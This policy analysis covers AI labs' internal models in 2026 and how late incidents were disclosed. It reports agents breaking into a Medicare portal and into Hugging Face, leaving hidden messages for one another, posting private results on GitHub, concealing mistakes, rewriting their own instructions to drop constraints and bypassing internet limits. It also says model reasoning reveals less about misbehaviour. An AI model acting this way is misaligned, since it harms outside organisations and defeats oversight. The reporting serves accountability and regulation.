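The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read, yet outsiders checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several programs then checked the proof. Two of them have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false argument, which guards against a flaw in Lean itself.

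On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version the next day and found no errors. A readable account of the argument is still incomplete. OpenAI's October manuscripts make a weaker claim about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. That claim is true if the hypothesis is, but OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

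| Result | Found inside | Announced | Disclosure lag | Verification by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem of 1946 | Not public | May | Unknown | Reported as solved |
| Navier–Stokes | 5 September | 8 September | 3 days | Lean proof published, but it differs from the paper |
| 722 manuscripts | Not public | 6 October | Unknown | Many Lean proofs; others unconfirmed |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya | 18 October | 26 October | 8 days | Lean proof published; outside review under way |
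| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 16 October | 26 October | 10 days | Lean proof published; outside review under way |
| Yang–Mills existence | 9 September | 26 October | 47 days | Committee accepts the Lean proof; written proof withheld in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | By 15 November | 20 November | At least 5 days | Lean proof certified; Clay Institute undecided on the prize |

The date for the Riemann proof comes from Alpöge's remark that he texted Anthropic's chief executive about the solution late on the Sunday before he published it. He also suggested that he had waited for the company's shares to start trading that Thursday.

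These dates partly reverse the pattern in the original argument, because OpenAI's staff saw the discoveries in a burst and delays spread them out for everyone else. Inside OpenAI, the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs came four days apart, and a related proof about the theory of the strong nuclear force followed nine days later. The public learned of these results over seven weeks, then waited another two weeks for the committee's verdict.

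### Why insiders were surprised too

Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results started once it upgraded to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Colleagues who had worked in mathematics found it "deeply surreal" to watch answers to questions they had long thought about arrive in a single Slack thread. Anthropic's expectations were also wrong. In August, it said it was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

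Outsiders had even less warning. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

Small, steady improvements can produce a sudden ability when a task requires many things to go right. Suppose a proof needs 500 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the proof in fewer than 1% of its attempts. At 99.9%, it will succeed in 61%, though the improvement would hardly be visible on a chart of accuracy per step. With real proofs, the effect is weaker because a model can notice a mistake and go back, but a late error can still ruin a long argument.

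The choice of test may also have made the change look more abrupt than it was. An open problem counts as either solved or unsolved, so a model gets no credit for a partial solution. OpenAI expanded this kind of testing after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, so it had no easier test that could show steady progress. A record of partial solutions might have shown gradual improvement. The Erdős result in May fits that possibility, as does Alpöge's claim in July that he had solved the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, with Claude. Still, staff who had access to these models every day did not predict what happened in September.

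### Could AI research change as suddenly?

Pachocki argues that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and that "as soon as 2027" AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession. Such advances would make the next models better at finding more of them. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI's ability to build AI.

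But mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of progress. A computer can check a finished proof, and the model can easily try again. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments. A new pretraining method may look promising on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding that out takes time and computing power.

OpenAI's claims about its own research were more modest than its claims about mathematics. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, the company said it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that the agents still needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

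In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results as showing that its models' unaided performance on real research tasks had stayed flat. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an assistant that needs correction can still save a researcher time. If Naam is right, the models improved sharply at mathematics without improving as much at the work that would speed up development of the next models. But the mathematics results only began to arrive that month, so his reading may not reflect OpenAI's strongest internal model at the time.

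## How long labs took to report incidents with internal agents

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it. The same week, the company emailed an Australian government agency about an internal agent that had broken into one of the agency's websites nearly twelve weeks earlier.

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had got into outside systems or ignored instructions during internal training and testing. Some of these incidents have dates that outsiders can check, so it is possible to measure how long the news took to get out and where the time went:

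disclosure lag = time to notice + time to tell

The time to notice is how long a lab takes to discover an incident after it happens. The time to tell is how long it then takes for a given outsider to hear about it. A reporting rule can directly shorten only the time to tell.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public healthcare system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

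Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. The usual figure of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone the delay is 83 days, with 54 up to 12 August and 29 after it.

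OpenAI found the breach only because a different incident in July led it to review older activity, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). That review covered billions of runs. So for 54 days, OpenAI's staff seem to have known no more about the breach than the Australian government did. A duty to report the breach as soon as it was found would have removed only about a third of the delay.

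The 29 days are harder to excuse. When OpenAI wrote, it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that they informed the national cyber agency on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office found out nine days after the email. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that the public found out on 24 September. Part of the government had therefore known for the last two weeks of the public's 97-day wait. Some officials had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

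The email's claim that OpenAI had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, such as passwords or access keys, also seems to have been wrong. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for its response, and IT-Online quotes the statement as listing credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

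*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened inside OpenAI, based on a talk the company gave in August. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two attacks were the same incident. It told the public on 21 July. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion to notice it, and then at most a day to tell the public.

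OpenAI said in its first public statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over. Both accounts fit the timeline, because the team found the intrusion into OpenAI's systems six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Counting from 11 July, however, understates how long OpenAI took. Agents in an earlier training run had been misusing one of OpenAI's internal systems since 8 May and first got indirect internet access on 26 May. OpenAI cleaned up after an outage on 4 July and deleted messages that the agents had been leaving for one another. It first told the public about this message board on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026). Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 39 days to notice and another 32 to tell the public. A public warning on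 4 July would have come a week before the intrusion, though it might not have helped Hugging Face, which had no particular reason to expect an attack.

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, alongside a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research. It had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of May and June depends on OpenAI.

### Anthropic, Google and a later OpenAI case

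On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The public learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened. Google took about as long, confirming an incident from May around 19 September, after a press report. It is unclear how much of either delay passed before the lab noticed the incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months afterwards, so OpenAI was not the only lab to report late.

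OpenAI was much quicker in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet use and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed and reported this within five days, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

### The unreleased models behind the incidents

The disclosures also revealed that unreleased models were already in use. On 20 July, OpenAI described problems with the model that had solved the Erdős problem in May. thezvi quotes the company as saying that it designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and that during limited internal use it saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. In one case, the model ignored an instruction to keep some results private and posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments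 have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and then resumed using it internally.

Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened. Staff were monitoring the model and acted on what they saw, so most of the delay probably came after OpenAI knew about the episode. During that time, OpenAI publicised the model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour.

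An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that taking down this "well loved system" had come "at expense to internal acceleration". Roon gave no figure, but the remark is direct evidence that staff used a model the public didn't have and that at least one of them thought it sped up their work.

The Hugging Face disclosure revealed another such model. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Customers had been able to use Sol for twelve days. A week later, OpenAI said the stronger model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It is probably the "highly persistent" model in Willison's timeline, whose training began on 11 June. If so, the public learned of the model within six weeks of the start of its training, but only because it had attacked another company.

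This prototype fits the prediction by Stix and colleagues that some advanced systems would never leave the companies that built them. It is weaker evidence that such systems speed up research, because only a small number of staff used it, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by CyberScoop.

The Medicare agent also ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was training the model to answer the detailed questions users ask, so the work was closer to product development than to automating AI research. The breach came a week after training began on the "highly persistent" model, so that could be the model the agent ran on. By late September, OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled after internal tests. Because companies often describe unreleased models without naming them, outsiders can't count them reliably, let alone estimate how far ahead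 of public models they are.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

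OpenAI published its voluntary framework on 16 September, with reports on six earlier incidents. They included models concealing mistakes and uploading files without permission. In one, an unreleased model rewrote its own instructions so that it would disregard its usual constraints. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months, but The Indian Express dates one of them to October 2025. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed the October incident only in March or later, at least four and a half months after it happened.

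OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often saved up several incidents for one report or described them in the system card of a newly released model. Incidents reported in a system card stay undisclosed at least until the next release. If a company delays a release by four months, outsiders wait four more months to read what the model did, and a model that is never released may never get a card.

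Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no deadline, and the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them, according to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*.

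Cases that affect third parties also go on this slow track, although OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware suggests that the slow track is why the six reports left out the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for five weeks. The deadlines therefore cover the mildest incidents, and they don't help OpenAI notice even those sooner. The law may not require reports of more serious incidents either, since one lawyer quoted by Transformer thought that state rules would not have required one even for the Hugging Face incident.

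### Did the lags get shorter?

The table lists the incidents in the order they happened. The last column shows the time from each incident to the first public account, regardless of who gave it.

| Incident | Event | Lab noticed | Those affected or government told | Public told | First to speak publicly | Lag to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, file uploaded for a citation | October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | About 11 months |
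| OpenAI, files shared between agents | April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI | About 5 months |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI, results posted on GitHub | By 11 May | Unclear | Unclear | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 10 weeks |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | About 19 September | Press | About 4 months |
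| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government | 97 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI | At most 5 days |

The reporting lag for known incidents appears to fall from eleven months to five days in less than a year. It would appear to fall even if companies had not changed, because a recent incident can be known only if somebody reported it quickly.

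Suppose twelve incidents happen at the end of every month, and companies report one of them after a month, another after two months, and so on up to twelve. At the end of September 2026, an outsider would know of eleven incidents from October 2025, with an average lag of six months, but only two from July 2026, with an average lag of six weeks. The average would have fallen by three quarters even though companies were reporting no faster, and ten of the July incidents would still be unreported.

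The best evidence of a real improvement is OpenAI's report on the September incident, but that is one case, and the company was already under intense scrutiny. The Medicare breach is evidence against an improvement. OpenAI discovered it in August and took 29 days to tell the agency, even though Hugging Face had already shown how much these incidents mattered to outsiders. OpenAI had told Hugging Face the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already gone public by then.

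Outsiders were also the first to report several of the incidents that left traces on their systems, including the wiki posts, though Anthropic itself announced breaches of other organisations. The incidents that OpenAI reported first mostly involved behaviour that few outsiders could have detected. If these cases are at all typical, outsiders are least likely to hear about misbehaviour that stays entirely within a lab, such as a model quietly spoiling its developers' experiments.

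Nobody outside the labs knows how many incidents remain unreported, so the table can't show the typical reporting delay or how often internal agents misbehave. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often such incidents happen. Published cases also often leave out details outsiders would need to work out the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

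Models' written reasoning also helps companies notice incidents, but it may be becoming less useful for this. Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. If later models reveal even less, companies could take longer to notice incidents, even if they report everything they find.

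## What regulators and outside evaluators are told about internal use

A sharp speed-up in AI research need not involve an injury, a break-in or a misbehaving model, so the rules on reporting incidents would probably not require a lab to tell anyone about it. A regulator would have to learn of it from routine reports on how the company uses its models internally. Three American states have passed laws that require such reports, and the European Union (EU) has a code of practice that covers some of the same topics. Under all of them, outsiders learn much less about a model that stays inside the company than about one that goes on sale.

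### California's public and confidential reports

In September 2025, California's governor signed the first of the state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially changed model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model. Internal use by a company's own staff, however heavy, therefore does not require a public report.

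Under this definition, Anthropic would not have had to publish a report during the six weeks when its staff used Claude Mythos Preview and METR tested it. It seems the duty would have begun with the partner programme on 7 April, the day Anthropic published the system card. OpenAI would not have had to publish any report on the research prototype that it never meant to release.

Under a separate duty, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing. The office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for submitting the summaries.

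Only officials with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, and California's public records law does not apply to them. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The public can read the company's general framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover internal use, but not its assessment of a particular unreleased model.

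According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed internal-use risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

Even the confidential summary might not mention that research had accelerated. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A company that had doubled its pace of research could conclude in good faith that none of these risks had materially changed.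 Its summary would then give the office that assessment, perhaps without any figures on the pace of research.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as SB 53 does and requires the same public report and confidential summaries. But a developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the agreement of an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may share the summaries with other government bodies.

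Large developers must also register in New York. The office learns from the registration who owns each company and whom to contact, but not which models the company has. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a model that staff used only in California might fall outside it.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an almost identical duty to summarise internal-use risks for the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The law also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after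 a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and whether its internal controls work. The law sets no limit on the speed of research, so a company could pass even if its research ran five times as fast as a year earlier. But an auditor checking whether the company had properly assessed its internal models would have good reason to ask what those models were. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted, so officials don't automatically see what the company has hidden from the public.

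The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to directly requiring companies to report on AI research automation. Its Measure 7.1 requires a company's report on a model to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing other models (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

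Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company has to provide this Model Report only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, they expect regulators to receive mainly the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. The code's duty to report serious incidents still applies throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it.

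| Rule | Report | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Coverage of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York from 2027 | Transparency report | Third parties get a new or substantially changed model | Public | By the day of deployment | None while only staff use the model |
| California | Internal-use summary | Calendar | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Catastrophic risk |
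| New York from 2027 | Internal-use summary | Calendar | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois | Internal-use summary | Calendar | Emergency management and homeland security agency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Catastrophic risk |
| California, New York, Illinois | Incident report | Critical safety incident | The same state offices; in Illinois also the attorney general | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | California and New York ask whether internal use was involved |
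| Illinois from 2028 | Independent audit | Calendar | Public, state agency and attorney general, all in redacted form | Every year | Compliance with the law, including its internal-use duties |
| EU code | Model Report | Company places the model on the market | EU AI Office | At that point, then after material changes | How the company has used the model, including to develop others |
| EU code | Serious incident report | Serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Applies even to unreleased models |

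The state laws take effect at different times. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed SB 315, gives 1 January 2027 as the act's expected start date, with the audits and public transparency reports to follow a year later.

### Does "deploy" include internal use?

The definitions in California's and New York's statutes settle whether internal deployment is covered. Wording elsewhere is more open to interpretation. In a 2025 report by Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and assessed whether their language could be interpreted as already covering internal deployment. The findings concern what lawyers could argue and do not establish an enforceable duty.

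Apollo Research considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal models, and offers at least four readings under which it would. One relies on the phrase "putting into service", which could include a company making a system available for its own use in the EU. That reading might not apply to a lab whose staff use the model only in the United States.

Kwon and Casper are more confident. They cite a recital of the AI Act under which a company that builds a general-purpose model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Staff who give an internal model tools and access to the company's infrastructure are usually building it into a system, so most internal models in serious use would count as placed on the market. The act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but they argue that speeding up commercial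 model development is not research in that sense.

If they are right about the recital, however, a company would apparently have to produce a full Model Report for such an internal model. That doesn't fit easily with their expectation that regulators will receive mainly the general framework. They acknowledge that key boundaries of the act remain untested, so a company that wanted to disclose little could probably find a defensible reading that allowed it.

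### How far could a lab get before the regulator reads about it?

Suppose a company closes a quarterly summary on 31 March, and its research speeds up the next day. From then on, its models' capability, measured by something like METR's time horizon, doubles every four months. The next summary covers April to June. If the company takes a month to write and submit it, and an official reads it at once, the regulator hears of the change at the end of July:

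growth before the regulator reads = 2^(delay / doubling time) = 2^(4/4) = 2

Capability has already doubled. If the speed-up is strong enough to bring the doubling time down to two months, capability has quadrupled.

| When the regulator finds out | Delay | Growth with a four-month doubling time | Growth with a two-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day the next summary closes | 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
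| A month later, on reading it | 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| On reading the summary after that | 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| From an annual audit, four months after the year ends | 16 months | 16 times | 256 times |

The example assumes a month for writing and four months for the audit. It also assumes the worst starting date. If the speed-up is equally likely to begin on any day of the quarter, an official reads about it after two and a half months on average, and growth by then is about 1.5 times at the slower rate.

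Even so, seven months may be more realistic than four, because a company that looks for a "sustained" acceleration, as Anthropic does, could reasonably wait for a second unusual quarter before reporting the acceleration. For the same reason, monthly reports would help less than one might expect.

A quarterly summary could have told a regulator about Mythos Preview after the public already knew of it. If one summary had covered the period up to 23 February, the day before Anthropic's staff began using the model, the next would have covered the period up to 23 May, more than six weeks after the system card was published. A confidential summary gives a regulator an advantage over the public only if it arrives before the company discloses the model.

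### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that these laws share. The first is that their scope is ambiguous. In California and New York, a company's framework must explain how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively", so a company could treat months of heavy use as continued testing. This matters less for the confidential summaries than Kwon and Casper imply, because companies must submit summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, extensive or not.

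Another gap comes from assessing a system at fixed times while it keeps changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day through February, connects it to new tools and changes how staff use it. By March, the model may be far more capable, though the company judged each change too small to report. The EU code is meant to prevent this by requiring updates when a model's capabilities change materially, such as after it gets additional tools, but the company decides which changes are material.

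A gradual acceleration would be especially easy to miss under such a rule. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a company can honestly report that no single step was significant, even if the steps are coming twice as often.

Regulators still can't independently find out which internal models exist or what they can do. They can learn about a public model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Outsiders see little evidence of this kind about internal models, although the break-in at Hugging Face was an exception. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper observe that officials can use such a power only if they already know which company to ask and what to ask for.

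Whistleblowers could fill some of this gap. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. An ordinary researcher who noticed that experiments were suddenly succeeding twice as often might not hold such a job or consider the change dangerous. California's general whistleblower law applies to other employees, but only to reports of legal violations. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

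Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site with access to monitoring data. They suggest several alternatives to reports on a fixed schedule, including a duty to report that begins when a model does work the company relies on, or when the company has used a set amount of computing power to run it. A company can describe its reliance on a model in self-serving terms, while computing power is easier to check but may not track risk. A computing threshold looks promising for detecting an acceleration, since a lab that automated its research would probably run its internal models a great deal.

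### What companies could report, and what it would cost them

None of the rules gives a detailed list of what to disclose about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose one, with questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on benchmarks relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to them.
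- **Usage:** what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** what monitoring is in place and how the company has tested it.
- **Governance:** which uses are off limits, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

Their definition of an internally deployed model includes models that are also sold to customers, if they do privileged work such as AI research. This makes sense for tracking acceleration, because a public model can speed up research too, and a company may give its own staff more computing power or fewer restrictions than its customers get.

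The capability questions would reveal the most about the gap between internal and public models, but Charnock and colleagues concede that answering them has drawbacks. Details of a model's lineage could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal use could expose a company's research strategy and push rivals to speed up their own automation. Frequent benchmarking takes staff time and computing power, and the most relevant tests may be close to saturation.

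They think companies can manage most of these drawbacks by giving details to regulators or auditors first and publishing a summary after a short delay. Companies could normalise figures on computing power, or keep them confidential if publishing them might intensify a race. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets while keeping the regulator informed, but it would not help the public. They admit that it also would not spare companies the embarrassment of a regulator discovering poor safety practices.

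If a company can't answer everything, they recommend starting with four questions: which behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards it has, and how much of its training process human experts review. Only the question about capabilities is directly about the gap. None covers how fast research is going, so a regulator worried about acceleration would have to add that question.

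They propose a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had similarly argued in 2025, in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, that companies should disclose new capabilities closer to when they notice them. In the worked example, reporting a change promptly could save the regulator several months, but only if the company recognised the change and chose to call it significant.

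Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later count against them. But the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading labs. A company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation, which would happen only if somebody found out.

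### Access by agreement

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the fullest outside look so far at several labs' unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and about trends in the pace of progress. State laws don't explicitly require labs to disclose those trends.

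METR designed the review to examine companies rather than individual models, and to be repeated periodically regardless of releases. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text.

The companies had other ways to limit what was published. Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that its need for good working relationships influenced these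 decisions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The process was also slow compared with the AI progress it was meant to track. The assessment covered the four weeks ending on 16 March, so readers in May learned about the situation roughly two months earlier. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If the two reviews were eight months apart and capability doubled every four months, the models would be four times as capable at the second review.

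An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with standing access to a lab's internal systems and data, and so would not have to wait for the next review. Amodei proposed this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

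METR's investigation of Anthropic gives some idea of what an embedded evaluator could achieve. METR published its findings a week after it finished studying the company's records, far sooner than a quarterly summary would have allowed, though with heavy redactions. How useful the pledges are to outsiders will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish and whether they can warn a regulator without the company's permission.

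Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including all four from METR's pilot, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its auditors could start work well before Illinois requires auditors in 2028. But if they reported only to the boards, regulators would still have to wait for the quarterly summaries.

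## What rival developers can see

Rival developers can judge how fast a competitor is moving without a regulator or an auditor, because they build similar models and can compare each new release with their own unreleased work. The jump they see is usually smaller than the one the public sees. Suppose a company releases a model 10 ECI points above anything on sale. A rival whose best internal model is already 7 points above anything on sale sees a jump of only 3.

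### How rivals learn about the leader

Rivals learn most from the products they can buy. They can run private tests on a released model, use it in their own research, and train on its answers. In the last method, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The developer's model picks up some of the strong model's ability with relatively little effort, because imitating a good solution takes much less work than finding one. Companies also do this with their own models. Anthropic, for example, reportedly used Claude 3.5 Opus to write training data for Sonnet.

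If the leader stops releasing models, its rivals can no longer use its new models for research or train their own models on the outputs, while the leader can still do both. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) expects this to give companies a growing reason to keep their best models to themselves.

How much rivals would lose depends on how heavily they rely on distillation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. British and American government institutes tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat the previous best open-weight model but was far behind the American leaders, and distillation may be the reason. American companies restrict what customers can do with their models in cybersecurity, so a developer distilling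 those models might find few cybersecurity answers to copy. Other developers may not need distillation at all. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* claims "zero distillation" for the seven models Microsoft launched in June 2026.

Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. A company can't prevent this by withholding a model. But what these researchers know is worth less if research speeds up or AI systems do most of the work.

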